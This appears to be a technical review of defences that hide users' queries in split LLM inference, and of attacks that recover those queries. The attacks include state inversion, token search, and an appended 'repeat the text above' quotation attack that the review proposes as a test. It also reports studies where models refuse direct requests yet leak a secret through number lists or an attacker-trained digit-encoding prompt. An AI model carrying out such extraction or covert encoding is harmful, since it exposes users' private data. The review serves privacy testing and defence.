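The 0% in the last column is much weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. The hinge loss penalises any z that points in a similar direction to h, and the rescaling gives both vectors the same length r, so the distance between them is r · √(2 − 2 cos(h, z)), or about 1.4 r when the cosine is near zero. Training has therefore pushed z away from the entry that the attacker hopes to find nearby. The attack tests whether the encryptor met its training objective, so z could still reveal the token even when the attack fails.

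### A right angle hides nothing by itself

Suppose a fixed rotation splits the numbers of an embedding into pairs and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The new vector is exactly orthogonal to the old one and has the same length, so the cosine penalty is zero for every token. A search in the ordinary embedding table would fail, but an attacker who knows the rule can reverse it, or apply it once to the whole table, and then read every token without error.

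Noorbakhsh and colleagues prove the general statement. If a deterministic map φ is injective (one-to-one), then

I(φ(h); x) = I(h; x),

where x is the query and I is mutual information. Processing a state cannot add information about the query, so the left side is at most the right. But φ has an inverse on its outputs, so computing h from φ(h) is also just processing, and the right side is at most the left.

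A perturbation of the form h + p(h) is injective if p varies more slowly than its input, as many small learned corrections do. Noorbakhsh and colleagues also count perturbations of bounded size as injective, but bounded size alone doesn't guarantee this, because a small perturbation can still vary quickly.

The theorem applies when the attacker knows the whole map. With an unknown random key, the replacement for a given token varies, so the states could in principle reveal less. How much this helps OSNIP depends on the key.

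### What the key changes, and for which attacker

An experiment on Qwen3-32B compares a static attacker, which ignores the encryptor, with an adaptive attacker, which has the encryptor's weights. The adaptive attacker is tested with a wrong key and with the right one.

| Version of the encryptor | Static attacker | Adaptive attacker, wrong key | Adaptive attacker, right key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | 0.01% | 100% | not applicable |
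| Key, but no diversity term | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Full OSNIP | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% |

For the version without a key, the middle column gives the result for an attacker who has the encryptor. The encryptor is the same across that row, so the jump from 0.01% to 100% comes from changing the attacker. This version would have looked almost perfectly safe if it had been tested only against the static attacker, although anyone with the client software can read everything.

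Reading down each column shows the effect of the key. It makes practically no difference against the static attacker, who fails in all three rows, and none against an attacker who has the right key. Only the middle column changes, falling from 100% to zero once the diversity term makes the encryptor use the key. OSNIP's resistance to the adaptive attack therefore comes from the key, and the right angle contributes nothing.

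Cao and colleagues do not describe the adaptive attack's procedure. A natural version would encrypt every vocabulary entry under the chosen key and look for the closest match. If the key is wrong, this tests one guess about the key and gives little evidence about an attacker who doesn't guess. That attacker can encrypt public text under thousands of random keys and train an inverter on the resulting state-token pairs, so that it learns what the encrypted versions of each token have in common. Cao and colleagues argue that keys limit an attacker's ability to train such an inverter, but they have not tested this claim. Their two appendices on attacks and further experiments include no trained inverter.

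There is strong reason to doubt that these perturbations hide the user's words. Under different keys, the embeddings of "lithium" and "ibuprofen" each become a cloud of possible vectors, and the two clouds would have to overlap to hide which drug the user named. The diversity term only widens each cloud. The KL term works against overlap, because the model must treat every vector in the first cloud as lithium and every vector in the second as ibuprofen. The server's model has to distinguish the two drugs without the key, so there must be a way to do it. Words that lead to the same answer could still have overlapping clouds, but the names and drugs that the user wants to hide usually affect the answer. An attacker can test whether the words are recoverable by asking the model to quote the query, as the next section discusses.

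### The states move back towards the originals

Cao and colleagues' measurements show that their perturbation fades as it passes through the model's layers. They ran an instruction through Llama-3.2-3B, had the model generate 16 more tokens, and computed the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean states at each layer. The similarity was low at the input but rose quickly over the following layers, and the deep states were close to the clean ones. With random noise of the same size, the states stayed corrupted. Cao and colleagues present the fading as the reason the answers do not change, and it is a good explanation.

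The deep states are also a privacy risk because the server computes them and its operator can store them. If they resemble ordinary states, the operator can train an inverter on public text run through the unaltered model, without needing the key or the encryptor.

The vocabulary-matching attack gives some idea of what the states reveal. Cao and colleagues applied it to 200 texts, each encrypted under five keys. The table gives the share of tokens the attack recovered from Qwen3-32B, first for all tokens and then excluding stop words such as "the" and "is".

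| Layer | All tokens | Without stop words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.05% | 17.62% |
| 5 | 26.60% | 10.26% |
| 10 | 18.76% | 7.23% |
| 15 | 22.82% | 9.09% |
| 20 | 31.80% | 11.05% |
| 30 | 21.96% | 9.22% |
| 39 | 27.76% | 11.10% |

Cao and colleagues argue that most of the recovered tokens carry little meaning, so the operator gets the grammar but not the content. The difference between the columns supports this, but about one content word in six is still recovered at layer 1, compared with 0% in the nearest-neighbour test.

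These figures also underestimate the leak, because the attacker compares the perturbed states with those of unencrypted candidates without accounting for the encryptor. Its errors also accumulate along the text, which may be why recovery does not keep rising with depth even though the states become more similar. The perturbed states may also return only partway to the clean states in this model.

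Another of their experiments is consistent with this. They added noise of varying size to the embeddings of 1,000 prompts and found that both attacks did no better than guessing once the cosine similarity dropped below 0.3. They conclude that low cosine similarity protects the text whichever distance the attacker uses. But low cosine similarity is not enough by itself, because OSNIP's vectors are nearly orthogonal to the originals and vocabulary matching still recovered 48% of the tokens at layer 1. Most likely, the noise destroyed information the model needed, while OSNIP preserves it.

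### Adapters trained against an attacker

Noorbakhsh and colleagues take a more direct approach by training their defence against an inverter. The device runs the first four layers of the model, with a *privacy adapter* after each. The adapter compresses a state of, say, 4,096 numbers into r numbers, applies a smooth function and expands the result to the original size. Its output replaces the state completely. Because of the theorem on injective maps, Noorbakhsh and colleagues avoid the more common design, which adds a small correction to the state.

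During training, a network with 181 million weights tries to predict the token at each position from the protected states. The adapters minimise

λ · (−L_adv) + (1 − λ) · L_next,

where L_adv is the cross-entropy loss of this adversary and L_next is the server model's loss in predicting the next token. A larger λ gives more weight to privacy. The adversary takes three training steps for each step of the adapters, so that the adapters always face a competent opponent.

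Noorbakhsh and colleagues recognise that results against this opponent may be misleading, because the adapters can learn to defeat one particular network while the information stays in the states. They therefore also train a new attacker from scratch on the protected states. This attacker, the classifier of Luo and colleagues, is trained only on states paired with their tokens, without access to the model's weights or the adapters. OSNIP was not tested in this way. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B with r = 256 and λ = 0.5, the setting Noorbakhsh and colleagues prefer.

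| Text | Tokens recovered, no defence | Tokens recovered, training adversary | Tokens recovered, new attacker | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 50.8% | 63.4% | 33.7 | 90.1 |
| Medical questions | 88.7% | 51.0% | 53.7% | 25.9 | 60.1 |
| Legal cases | 96.7% | 51.2% | 53.8% | 7.8 | 11.9 |

The first and third columns of percentages come from the same type of classifier. Qu and colleagues' attack, which optimises free vectors, did slightly worse than both classifiers, at 46% to 48%. The adapters added 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time on a small edge computer.

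The adapters make the text harder to recover but raise perplexity considerably. Noorbakhsh and colleagues compare them with noise and other defences, and conclude that they give the lowest recovery among methods with usable perplexity, defined as anything below 1,000. That threshold is very loose, since the original model scores between 8 and 34. The comparison is supposed to use the new attacker for every defence, but the adapters' row repeats the training adversary's figures. On airline reviews, the new attacker's recovery against the adapters is 63.4%, barely below the 64.9% for weak Laplace noise at a perplexity of 75.2. The adapters keep a large lead on legal cases, where the same noise left recovery at 85.8% with a perplexity of 17.4.

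The theory is less convincing as an explanation of why the adapters work. It limits the information that a state can carry about its token to r times the number of bits per number. With r = 256 and 16 bits each, the limit is 4,096 bits, but a token from LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15, which fits in a single number. In another of the paper's experiments, the attacker still recovered between 83% and 95% of the tokens when each state was reduced to its 256 most important directions by a standard statistical method. Reducing the width therefore protects little by itself, and the protection must come mainly from the adversarial training.

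The adapters follow a fixed rule, and Noorbakhsh and colleagues assume that the operator knows the adapters' weights. Token-by-token search therefore fails only if different candidates produce the same state to within rounding error. A narrow layer can map different vectors to the same point, but the text can produce only a finite number of states, and the injectivity theorem for language models suggests that trained smooth layers will usually keep these states distinct. Noorbakhsh and colleagues tested two classifiers and an optimiser but not token-by-token search.

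They also argue that the adapters hide sensitive words better than common ones. With r = 512 and λ = 0.9, they report recovery rates of 54% to 58% for sensitive tokens and at least 88% for common ones. But their main results for the same settings put overall recovery between 23% and 45%, and the overall rate cannot be lower than the rates for both groups. At least one set of figures must be wrong or come from a different set-up.

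In one of their examples, the query "What information do we have for patients with Gangrene?" was reconstructed as "What information do you have for individuals with gangrene?". The scoring counts both "patients" and "Gangrene" as protected because the recovered tokens, "individuals" and "gangrene", are not identical to them. An operator would still learn everything of interest from this reconstruction.

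### Deleting the numbers an inverter needs

Fan, Wang and colleagues propose PriPert, a defence that alters the states just before the device sends them. They developed it from their attack, *ActInv*, which starts from random embeddings and adjusts them at all prompt positions at once. Over 2,000 steps, it reduces the cosine distance between the states these embeddings produce and the observed ones, then replaces each embedding with the nearest vocabulary entry. Deleting the half of the numbers in the states with the smallest magnitude barely weakened the attack, and its average of precision and recall on Qwen3-8B was still 96.6%.

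Fan, Wang and colleagues reason that some changes to a state mislead an inverter much more than others of the same size. They look for a perturbation within a budget μ that moves the reconstructed embedding as far as possible from the true one. The device estimates how the inverse of its layers responds to small changes. In the version they prefer, it uses this estimate to score every number in the state, sends the highest-scoring ones unchanged and sets the rest to zero. The sparsity is the share set to zero.

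The table gives the share of the original tokens that ActInv recovered from states after the fifth layer.

| Sparsity | Qwen3-0.6B, general questions | Qwen3-0.6B, medical questions | Falcon3-1B, general questions | Falcon3-1B, medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 85.2% | 89.4% | 90.4% |
| 0.3 | 50.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 79.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.7% | 36.3% | 45.8% | 57.7% |
| 0.7 | 14.5% | 17.9% | 21.5% | 31.4% |
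| 0.9 | 2.4% | 4.4% | 3.6% | 7.9% |

At a sparsity of 0.5, deleting the smallest numbers instead left 85.5% of the tokens readable in the first of these columns. The choice of which numbers to delete therefore matters a great deal against this attack. Fan, Wang and colleagues graded the model's answers with GPT-4o and report only a small loss of quality.

The paper's example prompt, about why some people enjoy being scared, does not clearly show where the answers stop being useful. At a sparsity of 0.5, the model took the question for a "classic metaphor for societal divides". At 0.7 and 0.9 it gave sensible answers, although more had been deleted. The answer at 0.9 is identical to the one listed for ordinary deletion at 0.7, which may be a copying error. If the example is correct, it also shows that the deletion hides little. The reconstruction at 0.9 is gibberish, but the operator can still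 read a reply about horror movies and roller coasters.

Fan, Wang and colleagues also guarantee that inverting the perturbed state gives an embedding at least μ/C from the true one, where C is the largest factor by which the device's layers can stretch a change in the embedding. They add that a nearest-neighbour search must fail once μ/C exceeds half the distance from the true embedding to that of the closest other token. The first statement is correct, but the second is wrong because the direction of the perturbation also matters. Suppose the true embedding is at (0, 0), its closest neighbour is at (10, 0), and the device's layers leave vectors unchanged, so that C = 1. A perturbation of size 6 can move the vector to (0, 6), which is 6 from the true embedding and 11.7 from the neighbour, so the search still finds the right token.

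The guarantee also does not apply to an attacker who tests candidates without inverting anything. Fan, Wang and colleagues consider an adaptive attacker of this kind, who would ignore the zeros when comparing states. They argue that ActInv already does this because cosine distance is insensitive to zeros, but the deleted numbers still count towards the length of the candidate's state. Suppose that the true state is (3, 4) and the device sends (3, 0). Their cosine similarity is only 0.6, while a wrong candidate with the state (2, 0.1) scores 0.999, so ActInv would prefer the wrong candidate.

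An attacker who compares only the unchanged numbers would see that 3 matches exactly and 2 does not. Even at a sparsity of 0.9, a state of 1,024 numbers keeps about 100 exact values, which should be more than enough to identify one token in the vocabulary. In the threat model of Fan, Wang and colleagues, the operator has the weights needed to run this search one token at a time. When they compared attacks, they ran SipIt only on unaltered and noised states.

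## Asking the model to quote the query

In split inference, the server's model answers the user's question from the perturbed states. The server's operator can therefore read the query without inverting those states, by adding an instruction after the query that asks the model to write it out. A *verbatim quotation test* checks whether this works by asking the defended model to repeat the query word for word from the perturbed states.

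Suppose the device sends perturbed embeddings of "Can Maria Keller stop taking lithium?". The operator stores them and answers the user as usual. It later runs the model again on the same vectors, followed by the ordinary embeddings of "Repeat the text above word for word". The user notices nothing, and the attack needs no training data, search or knowledge of how the device altered the vectors.

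Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), a different group from Luo, Yu and Xiao, attacked the *key-value cache* in this way in *Shadow in the Cache*. At each layer, a model computes two vectors, a key and a value, from each token's hidden state. It stores them so that later tokens can attend to earlier ones without repeating the computation, and servers often keep this cache in unprotected memory. The researchers appended "Repeat the previous content" to a stored cache and let the model continue, which they call an injection attack. An older attack works on altered text instead of altered vectors. As *No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (2024) describes it, the server gives GPT-4 the perturbed prompt and tells it to regenerate each token.

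Language models copy well because they contain *induction heads*, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. After the model writes "Maria", an induction head finds the position after "Maria" in the query and makes "Keller" more likely. Earlier layers make this possible by storing information about the previous token in each hidden state, as Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*.

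If the device runs the first few layers itself, the operator's instruction has to pass through those layers separately from the query, and can attend to the query only in the layers on the server. Copying should mostly still work, because the query's states already contain the information about previous tokens, but the attack is simpler when the device sends embeddings.

### A bound on the chance of a perfect copy

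A defence that preserves the model's outputs closely enough must also preserve its ability to quote the query. The following bound is derived from the definitions, not from experiments.

Let t₁, …, tₙ be the query's tokens. Let Pᵢ be the original model's next-token probabilities after the unaltered query, the instruction and the first i − 1 copied tokens, and let Qᵢ be the defended model's probabilities at the same point.

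1. Assume the original model copies with certainty, so that Pᵢ(tᵢ) = 1 at every step. Every other term in the KL divergence is then zero, and KL(Pᵢ ‖ Qᵢ) = −ln Qᵢ(tᵢ).
2. If this divergence is at most δ, then Qᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ e^(−δ).
3. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it, as *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) writes it. Multiplying the n factors gives

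Pr(exact copy) ≥ e^(−nδ).

With n = 50 and δ = 0.01, the defended model copies the text perfectly with probability at least e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. With the same δ, this lower bound is 0.93 for the seven-token query about Maria Keller and 0.007 for a 500-token letter.

The last figure makes long texts look safer than they are because it assumes that the model samples each token from its probabilities. The operator can instead use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. The right token must be the most likely if its probability exceeds one half, and step 2 guarantees this whenever δ is below ln 2 (about 0.69). A defended model that stays within 0.69 nats at every step therefore copies the whole text under greedy decoding, however long the text is.

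Real models do not copy with complete certainty. If the original model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it copies 50 tokens without an error in 61% of random samples. A divergence of 0.01 nats at each step allows the defended model's probability for the correct token to fall to about 0.969, which reduces the guaranteed chance of copying all 50 tokens correctly to 21%. Greedy decoding is much less sensitive, because the divergence at a step would have to reach about 0.64 nats before the correct token's probability could fall to one half.

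The direction of the divergence matters because the bound uses the divergence from the original model to the defended one, as does OSNIP's training loss.

### Where the bound stops applying

The divergence has to be small along the copied text, but designers usually measure it on other text. Cao and colleagues tested OSNIP on question sets, Wikipedia text and summaries of 1,000 news articles, but not on copying. An average over ordinary text can also hide large errors on a few tokens. An average of 0.01 nats over 10,000 tokens could come from ten tokens with a divergence of 10 nats each. If the original model is certain of those ten tokens, the defended model could give each of them a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If they were the names and drugs in the text, the defended model would fail to quote the most important words despite its low average divergence.

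The operator also has to combine ordinary tokens with transformed ones. Under a secret one-to-one rule, as in the setting of Li, Yao and colleagues, the ordinary embedding of "repeat" may mean something else to the model, or nothing, so the model cannot follow the operator's instruction. This stops the simple version of the attack, but an operator who can obtain transformed tokens could write the instruction with those. OSNIP does not have this obstacle. The server runs the unmodified model on the perturbed embeddings, so the tokens it generates presumably enter the next step as ordinary embeddings alongside the perturbed ones.

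*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026) aims to protect the model's response as well as the prompt. The bound may still hold in such a system, but the quotation would come out in the same obfuscated form as the query, making it useless to an operator who cannot read it. An operator who collects enough of this output could still count how often each token appears and compare the counts with ordinary language, an attack the paper lists in its threat model.

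The bound also assumes that the server holds everything the model needs to continue from the query. If the device releases only one state, as in most of Bell's experiments, the operator cannot run the model on the whole query. A single vector can still contain a long text in a form the model can read. In *Memory Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2025) added a token to a model's vocabulary and adjusted only that token's embedding until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 60 English and Spanish passages they tried, including 20 that averaged 237 tokens. Of the 20 English passages of about 213 tokens, Llama 3.2 1B reproduced one and GPT-2 none.

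Sastre and Rosá's result shows how much text one vector can hold, but not that the last hidden state of an ordinary prompt holds its text in such a convenient form. They fitted each vector to a text they already knew, and they could not use the vectors for any task other than reproducing that text. A designer still cannot assume that a single vector is safe to release because it is small.

Finally, a defence can deliberately preserve a text's meaning but not its wording. The divergence is then large on copying and small on other tasks. Feucht and colleagues show that meaning and wording can be separated inside a model. They distinguish ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from *concept induction heads*, which copy the meaning of whole words. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with average values and gave the models lists of words to copy or translate. Without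 the token-level heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy random tokens, but it could still translate, give synonyms and copy English words.

When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token-level heads, the same model paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated, dropping a phrase and reordering the rest. Llama-3-8B turned a Python loop into a one-line expression with the same purpose. These experiments changed the models, not the states, so they don't show that a device could produce the same effect by perturbing what it sends. Results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

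Some defences directly target recovery of the user's wording. *Privacy-Preserving LLM Embedding Transmission for End-Cloud Collaboration* (2025) trains a perturbation generator to raise the cross-entropy of the recovered text, which makes a recovery model's output differ more from the original. But that output can contain none of the user's exact words and still reveal what they asked, like the paraphrase about lithium in the first section.

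### Why multiple-choice accuracy says little about quotation

The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits, however long the question is. The perturbed states only need to preserve the information that distinguishes the right option from the other three, which rarely depends on a surname or the exact digits of a patient number. A model can therefore score highly on such questions whether it can quote the query almost perfectly or not at all.

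Other tasks depend on the exact words. A lawyer who asks for a contract's termination clause wants the clause itself. A program can break if the model changes a variable's name while fixing a bug. A translated letter needs to keep "Keller" and "900 mg" unchanged, though other words may be replaced by near equivalents. An unfamiliar surname probably needs token-by-token copying more than ordinary words do, because it has little meaning for the model to use instead.

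An operator who can add instructions can ask the model to correct the spelling of a user's letter as easily as to repeat it, and the corrected letter contains most of the original. A defence that supports such tasks with readable output therefore cannot hide the user's wording from that operator.

Luo, Shao and colleagues tested models with noise in the key-value cache on both kinds of task. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and extraction with SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are short pieces of a given passage. The noise corresponds to a differential-privacy parameter of ε = 10⁸, which gives no practical privacy guarantee. They chose it because stricter settings reduced accuracy almost to zero.

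| Model | MMLU, no noise | MMLU, noise | SQuAD, no noise | SQuAD, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 26.2% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61.9% | 37.9% | 65.2% | 1.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 28.3% | 70.8% | 2.6% |

The 3-billion-parameter model kept some of its exam knowledge but lost almost all its ability to extract an answer. The other two models both ended close to the 25% that random guessing gives on MMLU, but the smallest still answered a quarter of the SQuAD questions while the largest answered almost none. A designer could not have used the MMLU score to tell which of them could still quote from the text.

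Cao and colleagues' summarization results are more revealing than their multiple-choice scores because summarizing is closer to quoting. On Qwen3-32B, summaries written from OSNIP's perturbed embeddings matched the reference summaries almost as well as those written from the original text, with a ROUGE-L of 0.182 against 0.183. The operator can also ask the server's model for a summary and learn what the article is about, even if the perturbation hides its exact wording.

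### Designing the test

A quotation test needs text that the model cannot guess. Even if the perturbation has removed the drug's name, the model may still complete "Can Maria Keller stop taking …" with "lithium" if the rest of the query mentions bipolar disorder. The tester should therefore add unguessable strings, such as invented names, random digits or random words, to ordinary queries. Four words drawn at random from a list of 8,000 have about 4 × 10¹⁵ combinations, so the model is extremely unlikely to guess them.

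Random tokens need some care, because some vocabulary entries were so rare in training that models handle them badly even without a defence. Feucht and colleagues avoid this by shuffling the tokens of a real document. Researchers use a similar idea to audit methods for keeping the examples in a model's prompt private. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such audit, ContextLeak, in which Choi and colleagues insert identifiable strings into the examples, write queries designed to extract them, and compare the worst leak with the leakage the privacy guarantee allows.

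The full test could run as follows.

1. Put a random string into each of several hundred queries, varying the length of the query and the position of the string.
2. Let the device perturb the whole query exactly as it would in normal use.
3. Append the operator's instruction as ordinary tokens and generate with greedy decoding.
4. Repeat step 3 with many different instructions, and with tasks that need the exact words, such as translation, spelling correction and answering "What is the patient number?".
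5. Run the same instructions on the undefended model.
6. Run them on the defended model again with the random string removed from the query, and count how often it still produces the string.

Step 4 matters because a single instruction can fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *PromptKeeper* (2024), a study of how to protect the hidden instructions that companies give their chatbots, collected 16 extraction requests from the literature and reported the average result. In a privacy test the best request is more informative than the average, since an operator can try all 16 on the same stored states. The undefended model in step 5 shows whether the instructions work at all. If it cannot quote the query, the defended model's failure to do so is not evidence that the defence works. Removing the string in step 6 measures how often the model guesses it from context, and that rate should be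 zero if the string is unguessable.

The simplest score is exact match on the inserted string. The tester should also report the *longest copied span*, the longest run of consecutive tokens that appears in both the query and the output. If the defended model writes "Can Maria Keller stop taking insulin?", it has copied five tokens in a row but got the drug wrong. A score for the whole query would count this as a failed recovery, although the operator has learned the patient's name.

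Models often put a quotation inside other text, so the scoring has to allow for this. In an example from *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 returned a hidden prompt as an introduction followed by a numbered list of the prompt's sentences. The scoring correctly counted this as an exact match with all tokens leaked. In another example, GPT-4 replied that the task provided no text to analyse. This reply did not quote the prompt but still contained 22% of its tokens.

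The tester can also measure copying without generating text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a probe that repeats a random sequence and measures the model's average negative log probability on the second half, where every token can be predicted by copying. For a defended model, the first half would be the perturbed query and the second half the ordinary tokens of the same text. If the undefended model copies almost perfectly, the loss at each token is close to the divergence δ in the bound, so the probe estimates δ on the copying task. It also shows which tokens are hard to copy, and it can detect partial leakage in a model that makes one mistake when quoting and then loses its place.

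### Published results on defended models

There appears to be no dedicated benchmark for quotation from perturbed hidden states. In the closest published test, Luo, Shao and colleagues used 1,000 real chat conversations and scored the output by its similarity to the original text. They did not insert unguessable strings. The table gives ROUGE-L for three models, with and without the noise described above. The last column gives results for a token-by-token search on the last layer's noised cache, using a threshold that the attacker tuned by running known text.

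| Model | Quotation, no noise | Quotation, noise | Token search, noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.687 | 0.009 | 0.979 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.315 | 0.248 | 0.994 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled | 0.421 | 0.049 | 0.543 |

The assumption that a model will always copy the query did not hold for these models, even without a defence. The six models' average ROUGE-L was about 0.42 (second column). Several are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers used only the instruction that had worked best in their trials. The tuned search recovered the text almost perfectly from the unprotected caches of five of the six. For the sixth, a fine-tuned model, the attacker had only the weights of the model it was tuned from.

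LLaMA-7B shows most clearly that a failed quotation does not mean the noise protects the text. With noise, the model could not quote the text at all, yet the search recovered nearly all of it from the last layer. Quoting depends on the whole model working, while the search compares states at one layer and one position, where the noise in many separate numbers partly averages out. The noise was also strong enough to reduce the model's SQuAD score to zero, which made the model useless.

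By contrast, Luo, Shao and colleagues' own defence, KV-Cloak, blocks quotation and leaves accuracy on both question sets practically unchanged. It scrambles the cache with secret matrices and a fresh random reordering of each block. Quotation scored 0.000 on all three models, and the tuned search scored at most 0.044. The model can still answer well because it undoes the scrambling inside protected hardware, where the keys stay. The operator holds the scrambled cache but can only feed it to an ordinary model, which cannot interpret it. KV-Cloak therefore meets the exception for tokens that the operator cannot mix, and does not contradict the bound. It also requires the user to trust the protected hardware.

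### What a failed quotation shows

If the model correctly quotes an unguessable string, the string must have come from the hidden states. A failure could mean that the states no longer contain the words, that the model did not follow the instruction, or that it refused to write words it could recover. Operators control the model, so they can try to fix the last two problems by changing the instruction or fine-tuning the model.

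Fairoze and colleagues put a secret number in the instructions of eight commercial models and told them never to reveal it. They tested each model with four different secrets and made five direct requests for each, ranging from a polite question to a demand for the whole system prompt. The models refused all 160 requests.

The researchers also gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing 20 random numbers, and trained small language models to guess the secret from the responses. These decoders recovered two-digit secrets without error from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, the attacker asked for random numbers that began with the digits already found, and recovered 82% of the secrets exactly from Claude Opus 4.6. This works because a model that has to protect a number tends to avoid it, so the number is missing from lists where it should sometimes appear.

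The headline figures overstate how general the leak is, because they are the best results over many combinations of task and decoder. Two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, never leaked more than chance on numbers of four or more digits. The leak also depended on the instruction to keep the number secret. When Fairoze and colleagues added other numbers of the same length to the context without telling the model to keep them secret, the decoder recovered only the secret one. A user's perturbed query contains no such instruction, so an operator could not expect to read it from lists of random numbers. Even so, a model's refusal to quote the query would be weak evidence that its output contains no information about it.

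Another of their experiments shows how much the form of the request matters. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each acted as a personal assistant with a nine-digit social security number in its files, and neither disclosed it in 350 direct requests each. The attacker then trained another model to write instructions that made the assistant encode the first digit as a number of exclamation marks. A fixed follow-up request extracted the other eight digits in the same code. The attack recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Claude and 29 of 70 with Gemini. A quotation test that uses only plain requests to repeat the text would have missed this leak.

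In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe a scene, such as an arctic landscape, without mentioning a related concept, such as a white bear. The model named the concept in 10% of descriptions without this restriction and in none with it. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect the concept in the model's hidden states. At the first layer, the average probe score was 0.16 when the prompt did not involve the concept, 0.79 when it forbade the concept and 0.76 when it asked for it. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B gave similar results when the prompt described the forbidden concept without naming it.

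The states unsurprisingly reveal a concept that the prompt has just named, and Ramnauth and Scassellati present their evidence as correlational. At the last token, the signal peaked in the first few layers and then faded. Averaged over layers, direct mention left a stronger trace than prohibition. The experiments also used unperturbed states. But the study separates two questions that a quotation test combines: whether the model writes the words and whether the states contain them. If the model does not quote the query, an operator can still train a probe for the diagnosis or drug of interest, or a full inverter, on perturbed states whose text they know, as described in the section on learned inverters.

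## Secret keys, shuffling and attacks without the key

If a defence follows a public rule, the operator can make training pairs for an inverter by running the client software on public text. If the defence also uses a secret key, the operator can run the software only with a key of their own, which turns "lithium" into a different vector from the one the victim's device sends. An inverter trained on these pairs learns the wrong mapping for the victim's text. OSNIP's adaptive attacker failed in much the same way when it used the wrong key.

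The operator still has the victim's states, without labels, and can collect them for as long as the key stays the same. The operator usually knows some of the text too. Chat formats, for example, put fixed markers around each message, so the operator knows a few tokens of every query. If the key always gives a token the same vector, one known occurrence identifies all the others.

### Computing on rotated states

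A key is only useful if the server's model can still work with the altered states. The device can arrange this by building the inverse of the key into the weights it gives the server.

Suppose a state has two numbers, x = (3, 1), and a layer multiplies it by a weight matrix W. Written row by row, with a semicolon between the rows,

W = [2, 0; 1, 1], so xW = (7, 1).

The secret key is the rotation Q = [0, 1; −1, 0], which turns any (a, b) into (−b, a). The device sends xQ = (−1, 3). In place of W, the server holds

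QᵀW = [−1, −1; 2, 0],

where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns exchanged, which for a rotation is also its inverse. The server computes −1 · (−1, −1) + 3 · (2, 0) = (7, 1), the correct result. The rotation always cancels, because (xQ)(QᵀW) = x(QQᵀ)W = xW.

This result is no longer rotated, so the server could read it. A full scheme therefore multiplies the weights by a second rotation on the other side, which the next layer's weights undo. The other parts of a transformer need more care.

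- **Attention.** The model scores pairs of tokens by multiplying vectors together. For (1, 2) and (3, 1) the score is 1 · 3 + 2 · 1 = 5. After the rotation the vectors are (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), and the score is still 5.
- **Activation functions.** These act on each number separately, so a rotation spoils them. A function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −2) into (1, 0). The rotated vector (2, 1) passes through it unchanged and gives (1, −2) when rotated back. Changing the order of the numbers does no harm, so a scheme can use a permutation here.
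- **Normalisation.** Most models rescale each number by its own learned factor, which a rotation would mix up. A single factor for the whole vector avoids the problem.

If W is public, the operator can also recover the key by multiplying QᵀW by the inverse of W. Here that inverse is [0.5, 0; −0.5, 1], and the product is [0, −1; 1, 0], or Qᵀ. Belikov and Fedotov (2026) point out in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* that this attack breaks STIP, which shuffles the numbers in every state into the same secret order, whenever the original weights are public. A designer must therefore disguise the weights as well, or keep the key out of them.

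### What each scheme keeps secret, and for how long

Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy from Symmetry*, build the rotation scheme into a model called ConjFormer. AloePri, described in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*, replaces each vocabulary entry with another and disguises the weights with noise and invertible matrices. ObfusLM shuffles the vocabulary and blends the embeddings of similar tokens. GELO mixes the states of different tokens with each other. KV-Cloak protects the stored cache, not the states on their way to the server.

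| Scheme | What is secret | How long the secret lasts | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| STIP | The order of the numbers in a state | Fixed | The numbers themselves |
| ConjFormer | A rotation of the states, more rotations in each block, and privately fine-tuned weights | One set per client or deployment | Lengths, distances, attention scores |
| AloePri | A one-to-one replacement of tokens, noise and matrices in the weights | Chosen offline, when the client prepares the model | How often each token occurs |
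| ObfusLM | The shuffled vocabulary and the blending | Fixed | Approximate distances between tokens |
| KV-Cloak | Two matrices, a marker and the order of the rows | New order for each block; the rest reused | Equality of rows that hold the same token |
| GELO | A matrix that mixes the tokens of a batch | New for each batch | The space that the states span |

A key built into the weights is hard to change. AloePri was tested on a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 with 671 billion parameters. To change the key, the client would have to transform the whole model again and send the server about 671 gigabytes, at one byte per weight. Clients with different keys also cannot share one copy of the model. Such keys will probably stay in use for a long time, so the operator can collect a lot of text under each.

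AloePri's developers report that it reduces accuracy by 0% to 3.5% on that model and runs as fast as ordinary inference. They also report that several attacks, including trained inverters, recovered fewer than 5% of the tokens. Their attacker knows the mechanism, which makes it stronger than the attackers many defences are tested against.

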